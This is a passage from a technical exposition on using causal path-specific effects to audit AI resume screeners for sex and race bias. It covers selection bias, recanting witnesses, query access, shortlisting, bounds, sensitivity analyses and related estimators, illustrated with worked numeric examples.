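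Selection could produce the whole difference in experience in the running example. Suppose half of the men and half of the women in a population have long experience, and sex has no effect on experience. Men hear about the job mainly from recruiters, who look for experienced people, so 35% of the men with long experience apply and 15% of the other men do. Women hear about it from an advertisement, and 25% of them apply whatever their experience. Among the applicants, 70% of the men and 50% of the women then have long experience, as in the example.

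The usual formula still gives a business-necessity effect of 4.02 points. This is fine as a description of the pool, since women's average score would rise by that much if their experience matched that of the men who applied. But it is not an effect of sex, because a woman in this pool would have had the same experience if she had been a man.

Fawkes and colleagues work out when selection is harmless, starting from a population in which the protected attribute is as good as random. The applicants' data can then support the right counterfactuals, in a standard model with independent background factors, only if one condition holds. The ratio of each person's chance of being selected to the average chance in their group must be the same as it would have been had they belonged to the other group. In the example, a man with long experience applies with probability 35%, which is 1.4 times the average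 for men. As a woman he would have applied with probability 25%, which is the average for women, so the condition fails. They argue that it usually will, since it requires the influences on selection to balance exactly.

They also give an example in which ignoring selection is unfair to the applicant. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study each day, but the person still earns grades good enough to apply to law school. Without the disability, that person would probably have been an outstanding applicant. A model fitted only to applicants would predict that, without the disability, the person would have been an average applicant.

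The recanting-district criterion doesn't detect selection bias, which Shpitser explicitly leaves out of his theory, so a graph can pass the test and still give the wrong answer for the wider population. Yu and colleagues limited their source data to people currently employed, reasoning that they are plausible applicants. Whatever determined who entered and stayed in each occupation may therefore have shaped the relationships between race, education and state of residence in the resumes.

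### What the standard fairness model leaves open

Many audits avoid drawing a detailed graph. They use the standard fairness model, which Plečko and Bareinboim introduced in *Causal Fairness Analysis* for people who can't specify every arrow. It sorts the variables into four groups:

- X, the protected attribute
- Z, the confounders, which X does not influence but which may share a hidden cause with it
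- W, the mediators, which X may influence
- Y, the outcome

X and Z may affect W, and all three may affect Y. The model allows a hidden common cause between X and Z, but not between any other groups. It places no restrictions on the arrows inside Z or inside W.

Grouping schooling and address into W is sensible for an auditor who only wants the total indirect effect. That effect is 6.76 points whether address affects schooling, schooling affects address, or hidden family wealth affects both. But the model represents these three cases identically, along with the case in which neither attribute affects the other, and whether the split within W is identified depends on which case holds.

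Plečko and Bareinboim recognize that the groups can be too coarse, because in their basic procedure business necessity covers either all of the mediators or none. They imagine a judge who rules that a tool for predicting reoffending may use prior offenses and the degree of the charge but not juvenile offenses. All three are mediators, so the basic procedure can't implement the ruling. Separating them requires a more detailed graph, and the auditor would have to ask whether a juvenile record influences later offenses or charges, because that influence would create a mixed route.

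The problem of ancestry arises in the model only if the auditor treats address as a confounder. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, while Yu and colleagues, who use the same model, treat address as a mediator. In the example with race, this choice changes what the result means but not the arithmetic. If address is a mediator and the mixed route counts as proxy, 4.70 of the 6.76 points are an effect of race through a proxy, but if address is a confounder, they are a "spurious" association and not an effect of race. The other 2.06 points run through schooling in both cases.

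Selection has no place in the model. Its diagram has no variable for whether a person is in the data.

### First names and addresses compared

First names avoid most of these problems when X is sex. A degree can't change a first name, and sex at birth is close to random in the general population. Hidden family background could matter, but it makes little difference in the example, where few women have male-typical names and the interaction is small. Discrimination by earlier employers and selection into the applicant pool are still threats. Names are less safe when X is race, because ancestry and social class may affect both what parents call their children and how the children do at school.

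Addresses can have every problem described in this section. A current address may result from schooling and pay, a childhood address may affect them, and family wealth and ancestry can influence either address. Address can also affect who applies, since people prefer jobs they can travel to. To treat address like a first name, an auditor would have to argue against each of these possibilities separately.

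| Graph | How the mixed route counts | Is the split identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification and proxy do not affect each other | No mixed route | Yes |
| Address affects schooling | As proxy | Yes |
| Address affects schooling | As business necessity | No |
| Schooling or pay affects address | As business necessity | Yes |
| Schooling or pay affects address | As proxy | No |
| Hidden family background affects address and schooling | Either way | No |
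| Hidden ancestry affects race and address, and race also affects address | Either way | No, and neither is the total effect |
| Any of these graphs, with data only on applicants or current workers | Either way | Not for the wider population, unless selection happens to balance exactly |

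## What does being able to query the screener add?

Dividing a gap between two paths takes two kinds of information. Write f(b, r) for the average score that the screener gives to a resume with experience b and name r. The average needed for the business-necessity path is then

E[Y(B(x₁), R(x₀))] = Σ f(b, r) P(B(x₁) = b, R(x₀) = r)

where the sum runs over the four kinds of resume. The scores f(b, r) are the resume-to-score link, and the probabilities are the applicant-to-resume link.

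An auditor with query access can find f by experiment. Because she writes the resumes herself, nothing in a real applicant's life influences which name goes with which experience. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true features of an object from the inputs an algorithm receives. An applicant's career is a true feature, while the line "eight years in payroll" is an input. To predict what happens when the inputs change, the only causal fact the auditor needs is that the inputs cause the output. She can therefore be wrong about whether address affects schooling and still get f right.

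She learns nothing about the probabilities this way. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim study which mixtures of experiments and ordinary records identify a nested counterfactual in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021). They break it into factors, each of which needs its own data. In one of their examples, the effect of exercise on heart disease that bypasses cholesterol depends on how disease responds to exercise and cholesterol, and on how cholesterol responds to exercise. Learning the second may require an experiment on exercise. If the data don't identify one of the factors, they generally don't identify the whole quantity either, however well we know the other factors.

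### Four levels of access

| What the auditor has | What this can determine | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Logged scores and each applicant's sex | The gap | Which attributes produce it |
| The same logs with coded resumes | Both links, in favorable cases | Effects of uncoded text and of combinations that never occur |
| Queries only | The score of any resume the auditor can write | The gap, and how sex shapes resumes |
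| Queries plus applicants' resumes and demographics | The split, if the causal graph allows it | Problems on the applicant side, such as hidden common causes and selection |

With logged scores alone, the auditor in the running example finds the 8.88-point gap. She can also see that most men score 76 or 54 and most women 70 or 50, but she can't see what separates a 76 from a 70, which could be a first name, a college or a hobby.

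Coded resumes from the logs can be enough to infer how the screener behaves, and the identification formulas for ordinary data assume an auditor who has only such records. But logs contain only the resumes that people sent. Janzing and colleagues give an example in which an algorithm returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal in the data, so nobody could tell from the data which one matters. They show that one way of computing Shapley values, a popular method of dividing an output among inputs, gives half the credit to the ignored input. The ignored input gets no credit if the calculation sets each input by intervention.

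Text that the auditor did not code is a more common problem. Suppose long experience adds 15 points to a resume's score and a well-written job description adds 10. If 75% of applicants with long experience have good descriptions and 25% of the others do, the two groups' average scores in the logs differ by 20 points. An auditor who takes one resume and changes only the experience finds the correct 15, assuming the edit changes nothing else.

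Queries alone have the opposite limitation, because they can measure precisely how the output responds to names but include no real applicants. Gao and colleagues paired fictitious candidates who shared education, employment history, age and gender, and differed only in name. For a second comparison they crossed race with gender, which gave 48,048 pairs of male and female candidates. In the running example, the same four scores would be consistent with a business-necessity effect of zero if men and women had equal experience, or with a negative effect if women had more.

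The measured effect of a name also depends on the qualifications on the constructed resumes. A male-typical name adds 4 points with short experience and 6 with long, so a test that uses only resumes with long experience gives an effect of 6. Among the women in the pool, half of whom have long experience, the average effect is 5.

Real applications solve this part of the problem. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) uses applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district and alters details that suggest race or gender, such as the listed name. If the auditor also knows the applicants' sex, she can measure how much names differ between men and women. In the running example, 95% of men and 5% of women have male-typical names, a difference of 0.90. Multiplying this by the average response of 5 points gives the 4.50-point proxy effect found earlier.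 Using men's experience instead, the average response is 5.4 points, and 5.4 × 0.90 gives 4.86. Both averages combine query results with applicants' experience, while the 0.90 comes entirely from applicant data.

### A direct effect is uncoded text

The direct effect of sex was zero in the running example, and the same reasoning applies to any text-only screener. Let T be all the text the screener receives about an applicant, and let e be the randomness in its output, so the output is a function g(T, e). If we hold the text at T(x₀) and change the applicant's sex, the output is still g(T(x₀), e), so the direct effect is zero for every applicant.

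Auditors, though, hold only the coded attributes fixed, and T also contains whatever the coding leaves out. When an auditor changes sex while holding those attributes fixed, only the uncoded part of the text can change with it. So any "direct effect" she finds must run through uncoded text, apart from errors in the estimate or the assumed graph.

If the auditor in the running example coded experience but forgot about names, she would compare women's actual average with the average they would get with their own experience and men's names. She would report a direct effect of 64.75 − 60.25 = 4.50 points, which is actually the proxy effect.

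This distinction matters for interpreting a result from Yu and colleagues, who estimated direct effects in 80 cases where the resumes did not state the applicant's sex or race. The effect differed significantly from zero in 49 cases, when chance alone would produce about four. They conclude that the models infer the protected attribute from details such as names and education, and use it directly. The models may well do this, but they can only infer sex from what is on the resume. The effect therefore still runs through the name or the education, and belongs to the path of whichever detail the model inferred sex from.

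Their coding allows such effects. To keep the estimates stable, they sorted first names into male-typical, female-typical and neutral, with a cut-off at 75%. A name that is 99% female and one that is 80% female both count as female-typical. Men in that category mostly have names closer to 80%, so comparing men and women within it partly compares different names. They also grouped states into four regions and seven education levels into three, one of which combines associate's and bachelor's degrees. Suppose a screener gives 10 more points for a bachelor's degree than for an associate's, and 80% of men and 60% of women in the combined category have a bachelor's. The analysis would then show a direct effect of 2 points, although the difference comes entirely from the degree.

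An auditor can use this to check her coding. She knows that the true direct effect of a text-only screener is zero, so a large estimate shows that the coding omits something the screener responds to, or that the estimator or the causal graph is wrong.

The argument covers only what reaches the screener as text. An application may include a photo, or a form field for sex that the software adds to the prompt. When Yu and colleagues attached synthetic photos to resumes, the estimated direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. An auditor can treat the photo as another input and code it as a proxy, which removes the direct arrow again. It is harder to handle a screener that searches the web for each applicant, because fictitious applicants have no web presence and the auditor's queries will not reproduce what happens to real applicants. People can also intervene. *Can AI Judge You?*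 describes a system in which an administrator may waive a requirement for a candidate, and an administrator who has met the candidate knows things not on the resume.

### Proxies that do not change the output

Suppose the auditor finds that the name never changes the average score, so that f(b, 1) = f(b, 0) for both levels of experience. Then f(b, R(x₁)) = f(b, R(x₀)) for every applicant, whatever the values of R(x₁) and R(x₀), and the proxy effect is zero in either order of the changes. This conclusion doesn't depend on the probabilities, so hidden common causes, recanting witnesses and selection can't affect it. This is the only case in which queries alone determine the size of a path.

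The condition has to hold at each level of qualification. *Null importance* (2026) defines an input as causally irrelevant if changing its value never changes the output distribution. Meeting that definition across a whole pool of resumes is not enough. For example, a screener could give 70 points to a resume with long experience and a female-typical name, 70 to one with short experience and a male-typical name, and 50 to the rest. In a pool where half the applicants have long experience, half get 70 whatever names the auditor puts on the resumes. An audit of the women in the running example would therefore find that names make no difference. But if the auditor first gives the women the men's experience, so that 70% have long experience, changing their names to men's lowers their average score by 7.2 points.

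Real screeners might behave somewhat like this. *Can AI Judge You?* reports one example, chosen after the fact, in which a model gave two candidates with different surnames the same score of 85 on a baseline resume, but 55 and 78 when the resume lacked two required skills.

A zero response also rules out only the routes on which the proxy directly affects the score. Suppose the screener ignores addresses and gives a score of 50 + 20B to the young applicants whose childhood address affected their schooling. White applicants lead by 4 points. If we assign routes by the first attribute that race affects, 2 of these points still belong to the proxy path, because they run from race to address to schooling. Editing addresses on resumes could not detect these 2 points.

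### Additive scores can be split despite a recanting witness

For two attributes that are each 0 or 1, any scoring rule can be written as

f(b, r) = f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)b + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)r + I·b·r

where f₁₀ is the score with long experience and no male-typical name, and so on. The last coefficient is the interaction,

I = f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀

which is 76 − 70 − 54 + 50 = 2 in the example. Averaging over any pool, real or hypothetical, gives

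average score = f₀₀ + (f₁₀ − f₀₀)P(B = 1) + (f₀₁ − f₀₀)P(R = 1) + I·P(B = 1 and R = 1)

The first three terms depend only on the share of applicants with each attribute. The last term multiplies I by how often the two attributes occur together, so the auditor doesn't need to know that frequency if I is zero.

A recanting witness makes this joint share unknowable, which is why the example with race gave only a range when the mixed route counted as business necessity. If the screener instead uses Y = 50 + 20B + 4R, with no bonus for having both, the gap can be split exactly. 66% of white applicants and 46% of Black applicants have a degree, so schooling accounts for 20 × (0.66 − 0.46) = 4 points. Address accounts for 4 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 2 points. Together they make up the whole 6-point gap.

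This does not contradict the theorem of Avin and colleagues, who prove that no formula works for every model with the same graph. Queries tell the auditor which scoring rule she actually faces, and some rules are easier than others. Le, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, reach the same conclusion for an outcome with a single product term. Without the product, the path-specific effects are identified even though there is a recanting witness. With it, they generally depend on how the witness's values under the two exposures are correlated, which no data reveal. (They also note an exception: the effects remain identified in a linear model where the exposure changes the witness by the same amount for everyone. That is hard to believe of sex and careers.)

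In most fields, the absence of an interaction is an assumption. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014) are reluctant to make it in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, because the different ways of dividing an effect disagree exactly when interactions are present, and assuming there are none hides the disagreement. An auditor can instead measure the interaction by submitting all four versions of each resume in a set.

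With additivity, hidden family wealth is no longer a problem, because it affects only how often degrees and addresses occur together. The auditor still has to know how each attribute on its own responds to X, and hidden ancestry makes the effect of race on address unknown. The result also requires the auditor to assign each mixed route by its last attribute. Assigning it by the first would require knowing how many white applicants would have degrees if they had Black applicants' addresses, and hidden wealth makes that impossible to determine under any scoring rule.

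With more attributes, only interactions between a qualification and a proxy cause problems. A screener may reward experience more when it comes with a degree, but this isn't a problem as long as both are qualifications and the auditor can find their joint distribution among men and among women. Interactions between a qualification and a proxy can plausibly occur, though. For example, scores stop at 100, so a name that adds 4 points to an average resume can't add 4 points to one that already scores 98.

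### Estimating the effect by simulation

With four kinds of resume, the auditor can submit each one and do the sum by hand. Real resumes combine hundreds of names with many states, degrees and careers, so simulation is easier. Daniel and colleagues describe a procedure of this type. They used data on 1,275 men in Izhevsk, Russia, to estimate how much of the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure runs through body mass index and how much through a liver enzyme. They fitted a regression model for each mediator and one for blood pressure, drew simulated values from each model in turn, and averaged the results.

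An auditor who can query the screener doesn't need a model for the outcome. The following steps are for the business-necessity path when she changes experience first.

1. Use applicant data to estimate how experience is distributed among men and how names are distributed among women, within each age group if age affects both.
2. Draw an experience level from the men's distribution and a name from the women's. If one attribute affects the other, draw them in causal order. For the young applicants in the example with race, this means drawing an address as for a Black applicant, and then a degree at the rate for white applicants with that address.
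3. Write a resume with these attributes, leaving everything else as it would be for a woman.
4. Submit it to the screener and record the output.
5. Repeat many times and average. In the example, the average approaches 64.27.
6. Do the same with both attributes drawn from the women's distributions, which gives 60.25, and subtract.

With 1,000 resumes for each average, the standard error of the 4.02-point difference is about 0.43 points. It falls to about 0.25 if the auditor reuses the same resumes and changes the experience on no more of them than necessary. More queries can reduce this error as far as the budget allows, but they can't reduce the error in step 1. If the applicant data cover only 100 men and 100 women, uncertainty about their experience adds a standard error of about 1.4 points, even with a million queries.

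Step 2 draws experience and name separately, so it relies on cross-world independence, an assumption that cannot be tested. Daniel and colleagues faced the same problem with body mass index, because they had to simulate each man's value both with and without heavy drinking. They repeated the simulation with correlations between the two values ranging from zero to perfect. The results barely changed because the interactions in their data were weak. An auditor can do the same by drawing experience and names together and varying how strongly they are associated.

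### Scores and shortlists

Many employers care more about who gets an interview than about the score. Suppose the employer in the running example shortlists everyone who scores at least 72. Only resumes with both long experience and a male-typical name pass, so the employer shortlists 66.5% of men and 2.5% of women, a gap of 64 percentage points.

Giving women men's experience first raises their rate from 2.5% to 3.5%, a business-necessity effect of 1 point. The effect is small because very few of the women have the name they also need. Changing the names first raises the rate to 47.5%, and then changing experience raises it to 66.5%, a business-necessity effect of 19 points. With the same screener and applicants, the order made a difference of only 0.36 points to the average score earlier.

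This cut-off turns a small interaction into the largest one possible. On the shortlist scale, f₁₁ is 1 and the other three values are 0, so I = 1. Other cut-offs give very different results.

| Cut-off | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Business-necessity effect, experience first | Business-necessity effect, names first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 98.5% | 52.5% | 19 points | 1 point |
| 60 | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 20 points |
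| 72 | 66.5% | 2.5% | 1 point | 19 points |

At a cut-off of 60, experience alone decides the outcome, so the proxy effect is zero even though names still change the scores. At a cut-off of 52, an applicant needs either long experience or a male-typical name to pass, and the order has the opposite effect.

Cross-world independence also matters more. At the cut-off of 72, the 1-point effect could be anywhere from −2.5 to 2.5 points if experience and names are related across worlds. An auditor who reports a split of shortlisting rates should give the results for both orders, because an average of 10 points would hide the difference between 1 and 19.

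If the model itself returns a yes or no, the auditor has to ask it for a yes or no rather than a score. *Can AI Judge You?* compares the two for four models by finding the cut-off on a 0–100 score that best reproduces each model's shortlist decisions. The best cut-offs ranged from 53 to 73. For two of the models, even the best cut-off had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on shortlisted and on rejected resumes) of only about 80%. MiniMax-M3 gave a software engineer's resume an average score of 72.0, and 59.5 when the resume lacked three required qualifications, but it shortlisted both versions every time. Changing the name on a resume could likewise change the score without changing the decision, or vice versa.

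### Rankings

When an employer takes the top half of the applicants instead of everyone above a fixed score, each applicant's result depends on the others. To ask what would have happened to a woman if she had a man's name, we also have to specify which names the other applicants have.

Suppose the pool is large, has equal numbers of men and women, and the employer breaks ties at random. Women have a 31.4% chance of being in the top half. If one woman gets a name drawn from the men's distribution and nobody else changes, her chance rises to 49.0%. If every woman gets one, each woman's chance rises only to 41.7%, because they compete with each other for the same places. The 49.0% figure is relevant to an individual complaint, and the 41.7% figure to what would happen if the employer removed the difference in names for everyone. To estimate the latter, the auditor has to simulate whole pools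 instead of single resumes.

A model that ranks applicants directly also responds to the order in which it reads them. In *Can AI Judge You?*, all four models chose the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. When the stronger resume came first, two of the models chose the weaker one more often than the stronger. In a test of four resumes in all 24 orders, the strongest did best when it came last. An auditor should therefore order resumes by the same rule as the employer. If the employer's software sorts applicants alphabetically, a surname can affect the result by changing the applicant's position in the list, even if the model ignores the name itself.

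### Random outputs and the deployed configuration

Language models can give different answers to the same input, so f(b, r) has to be an average over repeated calls. *Can AI Judge You?* calls each model 20 times per resume, even with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. With a fixed number of queries, submitting many different resumes once each is usually a better way to estimate a path-specific effect, since it averages over both the resumes and the randomness. Repeated calls help determine whether a particular edit makes a difference.

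With a shortlist, randomness in the scores changes the effect. Suppose each score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 4 points. A resume that averages 70 then passes the cut-off of 72 in 31% of calls, and one that averages 76 passes in 84%. The business-necessity effect becomes 6.7 or 16.3 percentage points, depending on the order, instead of 1 or 19. An auditor who averages the scores before applying the cut-off would get the wrong answer.

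For the same reason, the queries have to go to the configuration the employer uses, including the model version, temperature, cut-off, prompt and job description. Yu and colleagues, for example, told their models to act as "a strict resume screening grader", and a more lenient prompt would make a different screener. The queries also have to pass through the employer's software around the model, because if it removes names before the model reads the resume, names have no effect through the text, even if the model responds strongly to them in an auditor's own tests.

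## What can still be reported when the split is not identified?

An auditor who can't compute the split has several alternatives, and the right one depends on why it can't be computed. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis with high-dimensional mediators* (2026) lists the usual responses to doubts about cross-world independence: extra modeling assumptions, bounds, sensitivity analysis, or a switch to a different quantity. An auditor can also collect more data about the applicants or report a coarser division.

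### Bounds

An auditor who can query the screener often lacks only one number, which is how frequently two attributes would occur together in the mixture. Let p be the share of men with long experience and q the share of women with a male-typical name. The share of the mixture with both can't exceed the smaller of p and q. If p and q add up to more than 1, the two groups must also overlap by at least the excess. So

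max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(B(x₁) = 1 and R(x₀) = 1) ≤ min(p, q)

This share affects the average score only through the interaction I, so the business-necessity effect has a range of width

|I| × [min(p, q) − max(0, p + q − 1)]

In the running example, this is the 0.1-point range found earlier. Now suppose that the bonus for having both attributes is 20 points and that half of the women have male-typical names. The share is then between 20% and 50%, and the range is 6 points wide. Men lead by 14.1 points, and experience accounts for between 3 and 9 of those points if it changes first. Even with this wide range, the auditor can report that at least 5.1 points run through names.

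Recording more about the applicants can narrow the reported range. Suppose half of each sex is over 40. Among older applicants, 95% of men have long experience and 20% of women have male-typical names; among younger applicants, the figures are 45% and 80%. The overall shares are still 70% and 50%. Computing the bounds within each age group and averaging them puts the share with both attributes between 20% and 32.5%, and the width of the reported range falls from 6 points to 2.5.

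Some questions can only be answered with bounds, even when the average effect is identified. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) bounds the share of people whom a path harms, using the separate distributions of outcomes with and without the change. In the running example with a cut-off of 60, giving women men's experience would raise their shortlisting rate from 50% to 70%. That increase could mean that 20% of women would gain a place and none would lose one, or that 50% would gain and 30% would lose.

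Bounds on a direct effect are wider when the auditor can't query the screener. Robins and colleagues give the narrowest possible bounds for data collected without queries when the mediator and outcome each have two values. Suppose a screener ignores the resume and shortlists half of all applicants at random. If 5% of women have male-typical names, the effect that bypasses names could be anywhere from −5 to 5 percentage points under these bounds, because the data can't rule out a relationship between the random choices and the names women would have. An auditor who has queried the screener knows that the randomness comes from the model and can conclude that the effect is exactly zero.

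For more complicated graphs, *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) computes the bounds with a linear program. A two-valued variable with one two-valued cause can respond in only four ways: always be 0, always be 1, copy the cause or reverse it. We can therefore describe any causal model by how common each combination of responses is. The observed data and the path-specific effect are both linear in these frequencies, so the program can find the smallest and largest effects that fit the data.

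In the paper's simulations with a recanting witness but no hidden common cause, the true effect was 0.179 and the bounds were 0.177 and 0.184. When the variables shared a hidden common cause, the bounds for each of four subgroups were exactly 1 apart. For one subgroup, the true effect was 0.15 and the bounds were −0.45 and 0.55. Probabilities only range from 0 to 1, so bounds this wide are uninformative.

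The race example shows how a hidden cause can make the business-necessity effect very uncertain. Suppose hidden family wealth affects both degrees and addresses. If the auditor assigns mixed routes by their last attribute, schooling accounts for between 3.64 and 4.24 points of the 6.76-point gap. This range is narrow enough to be useful because she knows how common each attribute is and is missing only how often they occur together. But if address also affects schooling and she assigns the mixed route to the proxy path, she needs to know how many white applicants would have degrees if they had Black applicants' addresses. The data are consistent with any answer from none to all, so the business-necessity effect could be anywhere from −9.56 to 11.04 points.

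### Sensitivity analysis

Bounds treat every possibility equally, including far-fetched ones. A sensitivity analysis instead shows how the answer changes as an assumption fails by a stated amount. For two attributes that are each 0 or 1,

E[Y(B(x₁), R(x₀))] = Σ f(b, r) P(b | x₁) P(r | x₀) + I × Cov(B(x₁), R(x₀))

where Cov is the covariance, which is zero under cross-world independence. With hidden family wealth and mixed routes assigned by their last attribute, the business-necessity effect in the example with race is 4.04 + 0.43ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the degree an applicant would have if white and the address the same applicant would have if Black.

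An auditor cannot estimate ρ from any data, but the correlation between degrees and addresses within each race is a reasonable guide. That correlation is about 0.17 among white applicants and 0.18 among Black applicants. If ρ is between 0 and 0.2, the effect is between 4.04 and 4.12 points. An auditor who reports this range should also report the full bounds, because ρ may not be close to the observed correlations.

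Researchers have recently developed several versions of this approach. *Causal sensitivity analyses for indirect and spillover mediation effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) addresses a similar unknown, how one person's mediator under treatment relates to other people's mediators without it. It varies this relationship with a copula, a function that joins two known distributions without changing either. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) instead varies the difference between two averages that would be equal under cross-world independence. Setting that difference to zero recovers the usual formula. *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation* (2026) considers randomized trials in which the mediator and the outcome may share hidden causes. An auditor who can query the screener needs this less, because she can measure the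 mediators' effect on the score by experiment.

In *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) allow for hidden causes that the protected attribute shares with the mediators, the confounders or the outcome. They break each nested counterfactual into quantities that involve one intervention at a time, bound each quantity, and combine the bounds. A parameter Γ limits the strength of the hidden causes. For an attribute with two values, Γ = 2 means learning the hidden causes could at most double or halve the odds that an applicant is white, and Γ = 1 means it would not change them.

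This fits the graph in which hidden ancestry affects both race and address. For example, half of a pool might be white, with 80% of white applicants living in well-funded districts. If everyone were white, the share living in those districts would be between 70% and 85% with Γ = 2, and between 40% and 90% with no limit on Γ. Ancestry nearly determines race, so a limit of 2 is indefensible and the realistic range is close to the wider one.

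### Drawing attributes at random

Interventional effects avoid the unknown covariance by changing the question. Instead of giving each woman the experience she would have had as a man, we give her an experience level drawn at random from the men's distribution. The average score is then

Σ f(b, r) P(b | x₁) P(r | x₀)

which is 64.27 in the running example, however B(x₁) and R(x₀) are related.

The simulation described earlier estimates this same quantity. If cross-world independence fails, the simulation still converges to 64.27, but the path-specific average differs from this value by the covariance term.

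However, an interventional effect can be non-zero even when the path affects nobody. Suppose a screener gives everyone 50 points, adds 20 for long experience, and adds another 20 if an applicant with long experience also has a male-typical name. Half of the applicants come from families that give sons male-typical names and daughters other names, and none of these applicants has long experience. The rest come from families that never use male-typical names, and all have long experience. Men and women both average 60 points, and nobody would have scored differently if born the other sex. But when the auditor independently draws names from the men's distribution and experience from the women's, a quarter of her resumes have both a male-typical name and long experience. Their inclusion raises the average to 65, so she reports a proxy effect of 5 points.

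This auditor could notice that no man in the pool has both attributes. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, proves that the same thing can happen when only cross-world independence fails, which the auditor could not detect from the data. He also shows that, with a recanting witness and a yes-or-no outcome, the effect can come arbitrarily close to 25 percentage points in either direction even when nobody is affected.

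Miles quotes two defenders of interventional effects, who reply that this would happen only in "extremely unusual settings", because the people whose mediator responds to the exposure would have to be entirely different from those whose outcome responds to the mediator. Miles answers that ruling this out is a further assumption. Even with that assumption, the effect can have the wrong sign when the path affects people in only one direction, if at all.

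How much this matters depends on the audit's purpose. An interventional effect can appear even when no applicant lost points because of their sex, so it is poor evidence for a claim that some did. But Miles also relays the argument that research on group disparities may not need individual-level effects. An interventional effect measures how much the gap between groups would change if one group's distribution of an attribute matched the other's, which makes sense even when the groups are defined by a trait like race that nobody can assign. The 4.02 points for experience in the running example can be read this way.

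These effects also may not add up to the observed gap. In the example with race, separate draws break the association between degrees and addresses, and the two effects sum to 6.78 points instead of 6.76.

Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, propose a related definition that gives the chosen path its own independent copy of the background factors. This makes the effect identifiable even with a recanting witness. The definition has a similar drawback, because the calculation combines attributes of one person with the responses of another.

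### Recanting twins

Iván Díaz proposed a more targeted use of random draws in 2023. When a recanting witness would have to take two values at once, his method replaces it in one of its two roles with a "recanting twin", a random draw from the witness's distribution. Le and colleagues compare the resulting effects with the original path-specific effects.

Address is the witness for young applicants whose childhood address affected their schooling. To measure the route through both address and schooling, the auditor changes the address that shapes schooling, while giving the screener an address drawn at random from those of Black applicants. To measure the route through address alone, she changes the address given to the screener, while schooling responds to an address drawn at random from those of white applicants. A remainder term accounts for any difference between the sum of the effects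 and the gap.

| Route | Recanting-twin effect | Original effect |
|---|---|---|
| race → schooling → score | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| race → address → schooling → score | 2.06 | 1.92 to 2.00 |
| race → address → score | 2.66 | 2.70 to 2.78 |
| Remainder | −0.02 | None |
| Total | 6.76 | 6.76 |

For both routes through address, the recanting-twin effect lies outside the range of possible values for the original effect. The errors are at most 0.14 points here because the interaction is small.

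Larger disagreements are possible. Le and colleagues simulated a range of settings in which a path could help some people and harm others. The two kinds of effect gave different rankings of the paths in roughly 15% to 60% of settings, depending on the scenario, and had different signs in 5% to 43%. Rankings differed more often when the witness's values under the two exposures were negatively correlated, which no auditor can check. The size of the remainder did not predict disagreement, so the −0.02 in the table is not reassuring.

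Unlike other interventional effects, recanting-twin effects are always zero when the path affects nobody. They also have the right sign if the path never helps some people while harming others. They are therefore better suited to showing that a path matters than to measuring how much. For yes-or-no outcomes such as shortlisting, Le and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how far the recanting-twin effect can be from the original effect, which an auditor can compute from her data.

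### Grouping the routes

An auditor can also leave the routes that cause the identification problem combined. For the young applicants, she can report the earlier figures of 4.70 points for all routes that start with address and 2.06 points for schooling alone, and add that between 1.92 and 2.00 of the 4.70 points come from routes that also pass through schooling. A reader who thinks the route through both address and schooling is permissible can then move those points from the address total to the schooling total.

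For the older applicants, whose schooling affected where they live, the two groups are all the paths that start with schooling (4.29 points) and the path through address alone (2.47 points). When family background is hidden, only the total for schooling and address together is identified. That total is correct, but it doesn't separate qualifications from proxies, as the audit was meant to do.

### Splitting the protected attribute

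Separable effects replace the two incompatible values of X with two components that could in principle differ. For sex, these are the components mentioned earlier: one, N, shapes names and the other, E, shapes careers. In real data both always equal X. If names depend only on N and experience only on E, and nothing hidden influences both names and experience, the average score with E set to male and N to female is

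Σ f(b, r) P(b | E = male) P(r | N = female) = 64.27

The number hasn't changed, but it now predicts the result of a conceivable experiment, so it could be proved wrong. Robins and colleagues show that, without hidden variables, all such combinations are identified if and only if no variable responds directly to both components.

Splitting race into components does not solve the recanting-witness problem. Suppose one component affects where a family can live and the other affects how schools treat the child. Changing the first component changes address and everything that follows from it, including schooling. This gives the same division as assigning each mixed route by its first attribute. No setting of the components lets address take one value for the screener and another for the schools. If both components affect address, even the division by first attribute is not identified.

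### Measuring a hidden variable indirectly

Childhood address can be a recanting witness that the auditor can't see, because resumes rarely list it. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (Wu, Bai and Cui, 2026) shows how two indirect measurements can take its place. The literature calls these measurements "proxies", but "indicators" is a safer word here because they are unrelated to the proxies a screener might respond to.

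The first indicator might be the applicant's own rating of the neighborhood. It may depend on race, but once we know the neighborhood and the applicant's race, it must carry no further information about schooling or the score. The second might be a rough official figure for local house prices at the time. The errors in that figure must be unrelated to race, schooling and the first indicator once we know the neighborhood. Both indicators must also vary enough with the neighborhood. If there are five relevant kinds of neighborhood, for example, each indicator needs at least five values.

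With this method, the auditor looks for a "bridge function", which assigns a number to each value of the second indicator so that the measurement errors cancel out on average. Suppose applicants from good neighborhoods would average 70 points and others 60, and the second indicator is right 80% of the time. The bridge function is then 73.3 when that indicator is "good" and 56.7 otherwise, because 0.8 × 73.3 + 0.2 × 56.7 = 70 and 0.2 × 73.3 + 0.8 × 56.7 = 60. The auditor never sees the neighborhoods, so she can't solve these equations directly. Instead, she finds the function that gives the right averages at each value of the first indicator.

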